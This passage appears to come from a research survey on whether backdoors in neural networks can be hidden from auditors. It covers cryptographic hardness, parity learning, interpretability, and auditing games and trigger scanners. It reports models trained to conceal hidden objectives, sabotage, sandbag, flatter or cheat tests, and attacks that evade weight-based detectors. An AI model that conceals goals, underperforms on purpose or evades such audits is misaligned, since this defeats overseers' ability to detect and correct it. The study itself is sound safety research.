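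Structured lattices have algebraic patterns that make cryptography more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that earlier practical attacks essentially ignored these patterns, but the new one exploits them. It needs patterns of extremely large degree, while standard encryption and signature schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest versions of two of these schemes.

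The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues uses lattices without this structure, so the attack doesn't apply to it. According to CIRG, Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on mainstream unstructured systems, or in classical attacks on structured or unstructured ones, and other results in the collection strengthened the theory behind unstructured systems. CIRG calls this meaningful evidence for their security. The test was also fairly demanding, since Anthropic's AI had just helped disprove ETH.

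Attacks on unstructured lattices have also improved somewhat. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for learning with errors (LWE), the problem of telling slightly noisy linear equations from random ones. For certain sizes of noise, the algorithm takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). The divisor ln ln n is about 1.9 when n is 1,000 and 2.6 when n is a million, so the saving grows extremely slowly.

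The tools from the ETH refutation also give attacks on structured versions of LWE. Smart (2026) had ChatGPT write out the derivation of one such attack in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*. According to the derivation, the solver would start to give an advantage only at astronomical sizes.

A theorem about efficient auditors fails only if someone finds a polynomial-time attack, and these attacks are much slower. They could still affect how large a network must be to hide a backdoor from an auditor with a given amount of computing power, a size the theorem doesn't give.

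For ReLU networks, the assumption that the planted clique problem is hard was already less secure. Exhaustive search solves the problem in time n^O(log n), because the largest clique that arises by chance in a random graph of n points has only about 2 log₂ n points, and it is enough to search for one slightly larger. This is still too slow for an efficient auditor, but it leaves a much smaller margin than problems whose best known attacks take nearly exponential time.

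### The announcement of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but the companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They had already told the US government.

This has little bearing on the table. The companies state that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The announcement therefore gives no new reason to doubt the lattice assumption. It also doesn't threaten one-way functions in general, because any secure encryption or signature scheme implies that they exist. The black-box backdoor theorem holds as long as one such scheme survives.

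The announcement leaves the hardness of factoring and elliptic-curve problems unresolved, because both underlie the older cryptography that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. If factoring were easy, auditors could no longer rely on the theorem about shallow threshold networks, which is in their favour.

### Assumptions and cost of obfuscation

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) rests on the most elaborate set of assumptions in the table. For years cryptographers built candidates and broke many of them. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction that relies on four better-studied assumptions. The first two are that LWE and a related problem with noisy equations are hard. The third is that very simple circuits can stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random. The fourth concerns elliptic curves with a pairing, an operation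 that combines two points on a curve into an element of a finite field.

The pairing assumption is the most vulnerable. A large quantum computer would break it, so this construction offers no protection against an auditor who has one. kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that in late October, after ETH fell, researchers in Bochum posted a classical subexponential algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves.

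That does not by itself refute the assumption. Subexponential attacks on curves with pairings were already known, because the pairing turns a problem on the curve into one in a finite field, where faster attacks have long been known. The construction assumes only that breaking each ingredient takes at least 2^(λ^ε) steps for some ε > 0, where λ is the key length, and many subexponential attacks are consistent with that. Constructions based on lattices alone would avoid pairings, but they need newer assumptions, and cryptographers have found counterexamples to several of those.

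The same requirement helps explain why iO is so inefficient. In the usual construction, the security proof goes through all 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits, and an attacker might gain a little at each one, so the keys must withstand an attack of roughly 2ⁿ steps. If the best attack on a pairing with a λ-bit key takes about 2 to the power of the cube root of λ steps, then λ must be at least about n³. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 6,272 bits, so this rough calculation gives some 250 billion bits, or 31 gigabytes, for the key alone.

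Better constructions may reduce this, but for now the theorems based on iO show only what a future developer might be able to hide. An auditor today has more reason to worry about the simpler backdoors, which need only unusual random weights.

### Why NP-hardness is not enough to hide a trigger

A developer who translates a large formula into a network and uses a satisfying assignment as the trigger still relies on at least one of these assumptions. The developer needs to know the trigger, and so has to generate a hard formula together with its solution.

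An obvious method is to choose the trigger first, then generate many random three-variable clauses and keep only those the trigger satisfies. There are eight ways to place NOTs in a clause, and the trigger satisfies seven of them. In four of those seven, a given variable appears in the form that matches its value in the trigger (plain if true, negated if false). If a variable occurs in 1,000 clauses, about 571 occurrences match its value and 429 don't.

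An auditor can read this straight from the weights. In the network built from the formula, a variable has weight −1 in each clause where it appears without a NOT and 1 where it appears with one. A variable's weights add up to about −143 if its value in the trigger is 1, and about 143 if it is 0. Chance rarely moves the total by more than 100, so the signs of these totals reveal nearly the whole trigger. Satisfiability is NP-hard, but instances produced this way are easy to solve.

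P ≠ NP alone may not guarantee that a better procedure exists. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan proved in the 2000s that one natural kind of reduction, which chooses all its queries in advance, cannot turn the worst-case hardness of an NP-complete problem into average-case hardness for a problem in NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Other kinds of reduction might still work, but nobody has found one that does.

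Lattice problems have a reduction from the worst case to the average case, but the versions used in cryptography require only a rough approximation to the shortest vector. For these versions, both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs, so the problems can't be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm the limits on explanation queries, but the cosine backdoor would still depend on the separate assumption that these lattice problems are hard.

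## Whether gradient training produces networks of the hard kind

Whether cryptographic assumptions hold matters most to an auditor who suspects the developer. If the developer is honest, the auditor's main concern is whether ordinary training produces networks that are hard to read. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces error on the training data. Nobody has proved whether the resulting networks are hard or easy to read. The disagreement is partly about which functions gradient descent can learn and partly about how the networks store them.

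### Functions that give no signal

Cryptographic hiding relies on functions whose outputs look random to anyone without a key, such as the pseudorandom function in Christiano and colleagues' backdoor. Training can't discover such a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. Training is an efficient algorithm, so if it produced a network that predicted the function on new inputs, the function would not be pseudorandom.

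Gradient descent also fails on some functions that offer no security. The standard example is parity, where each of n inputs is 1 or −1 and the output is the product of k of them. The learner must find which k inputs matter. With 50 inputs, there are 19,600 subsets of 3 and about 10¹⁴ subsets of 25.

Parity is hard to learn because a nearly correct guess performs no better than a completely wrong one, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Suppose the output is the product of inputs 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses inputs 1, 2 and 4. The guess is right only when inputs 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time, and a guess with all three inputs wrong is right just as often.

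The gradient therefore contains almost no information about the correct subset. Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, y the correct output, and g(x) the rate at which f(x) changes as one weight increases. If training minimises half the squared error, the gradient for that weight is

E[f(x)g(x)] − E[y g(x)]

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on which parity is correct. Different parities are uncorrelated, so if we square this term for each of the N candidate parities and add up the results, the total is at most E[g(x)²]. The term's typical size is therefore at most 1/√N of the typical size of g. For parities of 3 among 50 inputs, that is one part in 140. For parities of 25, it is about one part in 11 million, and distinguishing such a faint signal from the random variation between examples takes on the order of 10¹⁴ examples.

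*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) made this argument for random parities and attributed the failure to the training method, since the networks can be arbitrarily complex. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extended the argument to any collection of almost pairwise independent functions, and to Adam and other common variants of gradient descent.

### The statistical-query bound

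Theorists make the limit precise with the statistical-query model, introduced by Michael Kearns. In this model, the learner chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of q over all examples, with an error of at most τ. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent on all the data at once fits this model, because each gradient is an average of this kind.

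If the correct parity changes an average by less than τ, the reply can leave that effect out. Each query is noticeably correlated with at most 1/τ² parities, so a reply that omits the effect rules out at most that many. Identifying the correct parity among N candidates therefore takes about Nτ² queries. At the table's tolerance of τ = 0.01, each query can eliminate at most 10,000 candidates.

| Parity | Candidate subsets | Queries needed, at least |
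|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 inputs | 19,600 | 2 |
| 25 of 50 inputs | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 of 200 inputs | 9 × 10⁵⁸ | 9 × 10⁵⁴ |

The gradient for each weight counts as a separate query, so training a network with a million weights uses a million queries per step. Based on the bound alone, such a network could learn a parity of 25 out of 50 inputs in about 13,000 steps, but would need about 10⁴⁹ steps to learn a parity of 100 out of 200 inputs.

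For small subsets, gradient descent can come close to this limit. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a version using only the sign of each gradient needs about nᵏ queries, which matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. For ordinary networks trained on a stream of fresh examples, researchers conjecture that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as nᵏ⁻¹. They have proved this only under extra assumptions, such as added noise, according to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025).

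### How far gradient descent gets in practice

Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained 15 types of network, including two-layer networks and one-neuron networks with unusual activation functions, on parities of 2, 3 or 4 among 10, 20 or 30 inputs. At the best learning rate, every type learned every parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. They also trained networks on a parity of 3 among 50 inputs.

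Nearly all these networks seemed to make no progress for most of training, and then their error fell suddenly. The gradients were slightly larger for the inputs that mattered, and training gradually amplified this difference long before it affected the error. Random guessing doesn't explain the result, because it would have succeeded near the start in some of the million runs of one experiment, and none did. On larger problems, though, the number of steps needed grew faster than the early results suggested.

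For parities over larger subsets, *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reports that the network in the 2017 experiments did no better than guessing once there were 30 inputs. Thirty inputs allow about a billion parities, one for each subset, but only 27,405 of these use exactly 4 inputs.

In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied where training gets stuck in tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that can represent parity. Under a condition on the size of the weights, these networks have no dead ends where every small change increases the error, but training reaches very flat regions. When a network has half learned a parity of n inputs, moving its weights a small distance r lowers the error by at most about r to the power n/2. For 50 inputs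 and a distance of 0.1, that is about 10⁻²⁵, ignoring constants.

Gradient descent learns practical tasks, so they must have some structure that parity lacks. Furman and colleagues mention one proposal, that parts of the answer are already correlated with the correct output. If that is right, a partly built mechanism already improves the network's performance, unlike a partly built cryptographic mechanism. The same structure may also help interpretability researchers, who look for components with measurable effects of their own.

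### Ways around the bound

The statistical-query bound does not cover every form of gradient descent. A learner that can read individual examples easily finds the correct parity, because each example gives a linear equation. With 50 inputs, a few more than 50 equations are usually enough to solve for the subset.

A gradient can reveal individual examples if the batches are small and the arithmetic is precise. Each example in a batch of b has weight 1/b in the average. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that if the error is below 1/(2b), a learner that sees only batch averages can do essentially anything that a learner with the examples themselves can do. Much ordinary training meets this condition. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the faint gradients found in 2017 therefore don't prove that gradient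 descent can't learn parities. But the known ways of exploiting this use networks designed to carry out another learning algorithm, and there is no evidence that ordinary networks do so without being designed to.

Whether training succeeds also depends on the starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, studied the parity of all the inputs. There is only one such function, so the argument from the number of candidates doesn't apply. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns it efficiently if every starting weight in the hidden layer is 1 or −1. If the starting weights follow a normal distribution, as is common, noisy gradient descent with a standard theoretical loss does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps. The network can still learn the parity after small random changes to the 1s and −1s, but not after large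 ones.

Training data can also include intermediate steps. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes how to split a parity of k inputs into k − 1 products of two numbers. A parity of 25 inputs becomes 24 products, arranged in five levels. If the training data include each product's result, the network has to learn just parities of two inputs, and 50 inputs have only 1,225 pairs. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that transformers can learn to do such steps internally.

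Worked steps help even when the outputs contain random errors. Without worked steps, learning a noisy parity of many inputs, the simplest form of learning with errors (LWE), is believed to be hard for every algorithm. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives the best known running time as 2^O(n/log n), where n is the number of input bits. Language models train on a lot of text with worked steps, so they can learn functions they would not learn from final answers alone. But only someone who already knows a secret parity can write out its steps.

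There is therefore a strong case that honest training on ordinary data doesn't produce cryptography by accident. That case doesn't cover a dishonest developer, who can hide a pattern in weights that gradient descent never changes, such as the random first layer in the cosine networks of Goldwasser and colleagues. It also doesn't cover a capable model that might itself choose a hard-to-find trigger, because gradient descent wouldn't have to produce the trigger.

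### Learnable functions in unreadable form

Limits on what gradient descent can learn apply to functions, whereas an interpretability researcher has to read a particular set of weights. A function that is easy to learn can still be stored in a form nobody can read. For example, a network can easily learn to output the larger of two numbers, but if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists, a developer could turn that network into a program that conceals how it computes the answer. Conversely, a parity of 100 among 200 inputs is practically impossible to learn from examples with gradient descent, but anyone can read a network that computes it if the weights on the other 100 inputs are all zero.

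Learnability does let a defender catch randomly chosen triggers, but without any understanding of the weights.

Even if training favours simple solutions, those solutions may not be readable. A cryptographic hash function fits on a page, and a programmer can follow every step, but following the steps doesn't reveal which inputs produce a given output.

A perfect preference for simplicity, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, would satisfy the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), because it would reduce any two circuits that compute the same function to the same smallest circuit. That circuit might be easy to read, but its small size doesn't guarantee that.

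Compression can also make a network harder to read, even when no one intended to hide anything. Many interpretability researchers think that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which is called superposition. This uses the neurons efficiently, but a single neuron then no longer has a single meaning.

ARC similarly says that most trained networks "remain largely obfuscated to humans" despite the efforts of interpretability researchers, but it uses "obfuscated" informally. People's limited understanding of these networks so far doesn't show that a better method would need an infeasible amount of computation.

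Even so, people have understood surprisingly little about small trained networks. Those in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32, according to a summary of *AlgZoo*. But ARC's standard is demanding, and few researchers have worked on these networks. ARC thinks the field has neglected fully understanding slightly complex models in favour of partially understanding very complex ones.

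### The evidence Adolfi and colleagues rely on

Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far "speaks against" trained networks having a structure that makes the hard circuit queries easy, but they cite nothing at that point.

Elsewhere they cite three papers to support their suggestion that worst-case analysis gives a lower bound on the difficulty met in practice. By their account, Friedman and colleagues found that simplified versions of a model can match it on some data but not on other data, and Yu and colleagues found that existing methods often return circuits that don't behave like the network. The third paper, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, reports mixed results for circuits from trained transformers.

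These results show that existing methods often fail, which could have several causes. A small, faithful circuit may exist but be infeasible to find, or the network may not contain one. The method may also be poor, or its users may have tested it on too little data. Only the first cause would be evidence of computational hardness, and to establish it, researchers would need trained networks that they already knew contained such a circuit.

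The evidence is more mixed than Adolfi and colleagues suggest. Some of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found in a trained digit classifier were provably as small as possible, so they had solved some instances of a problem that is intractable in the worst case. However, they had only 34 neurons to choose from, so this result is only weak evidence about large models.

### Modular addition

The best evidence that training can produce readable networks comes from cases where researchers have worked out the network's algorithm. The most studied case is modular addition, where small transformers learn to add numbers as on a clock face. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two such algorithms, "clock" and "pizza", which Zhong and colleagues reported and named in 2023.

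Both algorithms place each number on a circle. If the modulus is 12, then 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270 degrees. A clock network multiplies coordinates to add the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees. That is the position of 2, which is correct because 5 + 9 = 14, or 2 modulo 12.

A pizza network adds the two points as vectors instead. The sum points to 210 degrees, halfway between them, and doubling this gives 420 degrees again. But the sum's length depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For opposite numbers, such as 3 and 9, the length is zero, so the sum has no direction. The network compensates by using several circles, with the numbers spaced differently on each.

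Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two kinds of network apart. One of their measures, distance irrelevance, reflects how much a network's outputs depend on the distance between the two numbers. Another compares the network's responses to small changes in each number.

The clock and pizza algorithms may not really be different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. In a pizza network with a modulus of 59, for example, some neurons' responses cycle 15 times over the 59 numbers, or once every 3.9. If one of these neurons responds strongly to a number, it also responds to the numbers four above and four below, so it gives a rough remainder. Groups of neurons with other frequencies narrow down the answer.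 The paper examined neurons from each of three groups in this network and found the same pattern in a clock network.

Networks trained on the same task can differ in detail, and researchers who understand those details can still disagree about whether the networks implement one algorithm or two. An auditor therefore can't assume that an explanation of one network applies to another. But researchers were able to interpret both kinds, even though nobody designed them to be interpretable.

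Something similar happens in at least one much larger language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that the model uses a single base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times. This explains only one of the model's many skills. According to the same paper, a phrase such as "the addition circuit" also oversimplifies, because researchers often group several slightly different internal representations under one name.

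A network trained on modular addition may be unusually easy to interpret, because mathematicians already had the concepts needed to describe its solution and the researchers knew exactly what function it computed. Neither is generally true of a language model.

### Pseudorandom number generators

Networks trained to predict pseudorandom numbers are a harder test, because the data are designed to look random. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on linear congruential generators. These produce each number from the previous one using the rule

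xₜ₊₁ = (a xₜ + c) mod m

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 1, the sequence is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 and so on. It looks irregular, but in binary the last digit repeats every two numbers, the last two digits every four, and the last three every eight. To predict the 9, someone could copy the last three binary digits, 001, from the 1 eight places earlier, which leaves only the first digit of 1001 to work out.

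A transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to do this for a modulus of 2,048. It represented each number as a list of 768 values, which implies roughly nine million parameters in a standard design. Tao and colleagues found that the network grouped numbers by their final binary digits and attended most to the number that appeared a power of two places earlier. Its accuracy jumped at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and later positions, as expected from this algorithm.

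They checked the explanation by removing parts of the network. When they blocked attention to everything except the most relevant earlier number, the network could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones. They also isolated single neurons and found that each narrowed the answer to a repeating pattern of possible numbers, and that the patterns overlapped at the correct number.

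The explanation is less complete for a second network, which had four layers and had to handle moduli it hadn't seen in training. Tao and colleagues found attention heads that specialised in particular prime factors. Disabling the head for 7 destroyed the network's ability to predict base-7 digits, while its accuracy on base-2 and base-3 digits stayed above chance. Another head estimated the modulus from the largest number so far. When they replaced its output with the output for a modulus of 1,024, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024. They say that how the network computes the higher digits "remains unclear".

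In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers on permuted congruential generators, which scramble the same sequence by shifting, combining and rotating its bits. NumPy, a widely used software library, uses one by default. The transformers had four layers in most experiments and up to 52 million parameters. They learned to predict generators with moduli up to 2²², including ones with values of a and c not seen in training.

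Training from scratch was slow for the larger moduli. With a modulus of 2²⁰, a network was still right only 4% of the time after 75,000 steps. Starting from a network trained on a smaller modulus avoided this long period without progress. For a modulus m, prediction required about ½√m numbers from the sequence, or 1,024 for a modulus of 2²². If the same scaling held, NumPy's default generator, with a modulus of 2¹²⁸, would require about 9 × 10¹⁸. These generators aren't cryptographically secure, and Tao and Barkeshli leave to future work whether transformers can make progress on secure ones.

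They explained much less of these networks. They found that the networks grouped numbers by the lengths of the runs of zeros in their binary forms, ignoring rotation, and that the middle layers distinguished between types of generator. Disabling individual attention heads showed that several specialised in different generators. They left a full account of how the networks make their predictions to future work.

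The scrambled generators are probably the closest existing example of what ARC means by informal obfuscation. The rule takes only a few lines to write down, gradient descent can learn it at small sizes, and nobody has yet explained the resulting network. But this is thin evidence that an explanation is computationally hard to find. The same research group studied both kinds of generator and had more success with the simpler one, which could reflect how much effort it put into each.

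### Trained and constructed weights

A direct comparison of trained and constructed networks would be more informative. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) comes closest, with a benchmark of 210 tasks that involve reading, repairing or building small networks from their weights. GPT-6 Astra had one attempt at each of 1,461 problems. It could write programs to analyse the weights, but could not train anything and could run a network at most 50 times.

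Astra solved 83% of the problems, including all 448 whose answers depended only on the weights supplied. The benchmark's tasks include finding the largest output of a six-layer ReLU network over a continuous region, and deciding whether two networks agree on every input in a region. Both tasks are intractable in the worst case, so Astra's results again show that small instances can be easy.

Of the 243 failures, 241 involved weights trained on data. This fits the earlier experiments, in which language models read compiled networks better than trained ones, but it may not show that trained networks are harder to read. In 228 of those failures, the problem also depended on how the network behaved on real data that Astra couldn't see, such as photographs. Even a perfect understanding of the weights might not have been enough to solve these problems without knowing what the data looked like.

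Some of the failures also had ordinary causes. Astra sometimes treated a nonlinear network as linear, or treated networks with similar weights as if they would behave alike. In five groups of tasks where it failed, programs of 2 to 30 lines solved most of the problems. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on 30 problems from the tasks where Astra did worst. Those failures reflected Astra's limits, so a network that the best current model cannot analyze may not be hard in the sense the theorems require.

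## What audits of trained networks have found, and with what access

The weight-reading benchmarks use small networks and tell the solver what to look for. Someone auditing a language model usually has neither advantage. Researchers test how well such audits work with auditing games, in which they train a fault into a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is.

Most of these exercises follow *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They trained a model on fabricated documents about a study listing 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams that audited the model discovered the hidden objective.

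People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later researchers therefore often used AI agents, which can repeat the same audit many times.

### Queries only

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions flattered users, for example, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses at the hidden behaviour was right.

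| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Queries | 30.9% |
| Many prepared openings for the model's replies | Queries | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the model itself | Queries | 53.2% |
| Many unformatted texts for the model to continue | Queries | 58.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | Activations | 22.3% |

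The three best tools use a second model to generate varied inputs. One behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. When the agent had a model with this behaviour write the user's side of a conversation, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on models given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. None of the tools that used activations helped.

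These methods need only queries, but an auditor can't use them through an ordinary chat window, so the developer has to give the auditor somewhat more access. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, since every model in it has a planted behaviour.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who read the most suspicious ones classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's report and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations.

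Queries were much less effective at detecting deliberate concealment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic studied sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared three benign models and two sandbaggers, which it trained to imitate a weaker model's outputs so that their wrong answers looked like genuine errors. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could query the models and read their activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three benign models as sandbaggers.

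### Weights and activations

Taylor and colleagues' auditors relied too heavily on transcripts and prompting, although the activations held some useful evidence. They used probes, simple classifiers that here were trained to recognise deception from a model's activations. The probes correctly raised suspicion about one sandbagger, but they also gave false alarms because the other team had taught benign models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

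In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on that test. But it also improved some benign models, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The auditors' final score was two out of five. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers use this kind of training, to remove any sandbagging without having to detect it. The study had only one team of auditors and a handful of models, too few to estimate general detection rates.

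In AuditBench, the value of seeing activations depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models taught from documents and given the weaker training against confession, tools that used activations raised the average audit success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For those taught from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Audits of the hardest group of models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average across all tools.

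These failures don't seem to result from computational hardness. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored useful tools or misunderstood their results. Altering activations to encourage honesty made models report faults they didn't have, which misled the agent. In another case, a tool showed that a model represented the format of programming contests, but the agent didn't infer that the model cheated by writing code that only passed the tests.

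Better tools can help auditors find more with the same access. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, rewarding descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction. They then had an agent audit a model like the one from the 2025 game, without access to that model's training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs with this tool and in less than 3% with other tools.

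The fault was therefore readable from the activations, but not reliably. The tool's descriptions sometimes include invented details, and they depend on the layer it is trained on. When the researchers trained it on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the reward model that connected them.

### Training data

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent chat access, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. The agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%, partly because single agents tended to fixate on early guesses. The interpretability tools and the data search were both essential.

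The interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, may have been an indirect way of searching the data. Sparse autoencoders split activations into many features that are often easier to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the tool helped only when its own training data included the fabricated documents. Their own sparse autoencoder, trained on generic text, didn't reliably help with or without access to the data.

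Giving an agent more data could also make it less successful. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fabricated documents, did better than agents that could also search the data from later training. The agents with both sets of data assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly searched there. Those with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

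Anthropic was auditing its own model in these exercises. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who tested defences on a few hundred backdoored models, argue that defenders shouldn't count on having the training data. An outside auditor may never receive it, and an attacker could delete the incriminating examples after training. Anthropic also says that a real fault might come from extremely rare data, or from no specific data at all.

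### Scans for triggers

A narrower kind of audit looks for a phrase that sets off a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples 510 outputs, which often reproduce training examples.
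2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and scores their effects. With a real trigger, the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger words and the output becomes unusually predictable.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. The scanner often needed to find only part of a trigger to flag a model, because many models also responded to incomplete triggers.

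Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner mainly on fixed triggers and offer no formal guarantee. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and how much models memorise varies. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the scanner on their own backdoored model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) and found only weak signs that the model had memorised these examples.

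An alternative is to train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, so the two still differ on prompts related to the trigger. One backdoored model quoted Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Triggering prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones on average, and prompts that nearly matched the trigger scored 3.7 standard deviations above.

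An auditor can therefore notice an unusual topic without knowing the trigger, but only by testing prompts close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had an AI model write 518 groups of test prompts. They specified a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar prompts. That assumption is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

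Hughes and colleagues made the task easier by telling the defender what the backdoor does. A standard search for inputs with that effect recovered none of the planted triggers, though it found other inputs that got past the model's safety training. Another method, which also measured how sharply each word disrupted the weights involved in refusing requests, recovered 42% of them. Hughes and colleagues think defence is impossible without knowing the attacker's goal, because models contain countless harmless triggers, such as an instruction to reply in Spanish. The scans by Bullwinkel and by Haselhorst suggest this is too pessimistic for simple backdoors.

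### Triggers in the weights

An auditor can sometimes find a trigger without running the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), the auditor has the suspect model, the original model it was fine-tuned from, and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same original. The method measures how strongly the changes in the suspect's early layers act on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, and compares this with the same measurement for the clean models. The comparison is essential because even unrelated clean models tend to show large changes for the same words.

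The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two models of roughly 350 million parameters each. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidates. A related test for whether a model had a backdoor flagged none of six clean models.

Khilar then showed how an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When the attacker penalised the telltale measurement during training, the method recovered none of eight triggers, although the backdoors worked perfectly. The trigger still ranked first in at least one scanned location in each model, but the method hid it when combining the scores. Another attack, which left the scanned layers untrained and filled them with noise, also defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues report that an attack designed to evade their method succeeded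 only when it weakened the backdoor, but they tried only one natural strategy.

Some detection methods also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a method for detecting poisoned add-ons to language models that was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but only slightly better than chance at 7 billion. TrojAI, a US research programme on hidden backdoors, concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex models.

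Khilar's success is consistent with the undetectability theorems, because the theorems assume an attacker who constructs at least some of the weights, while the attackers in this case mostly relied on training with poisoned examples.

### Planted faults and real ones

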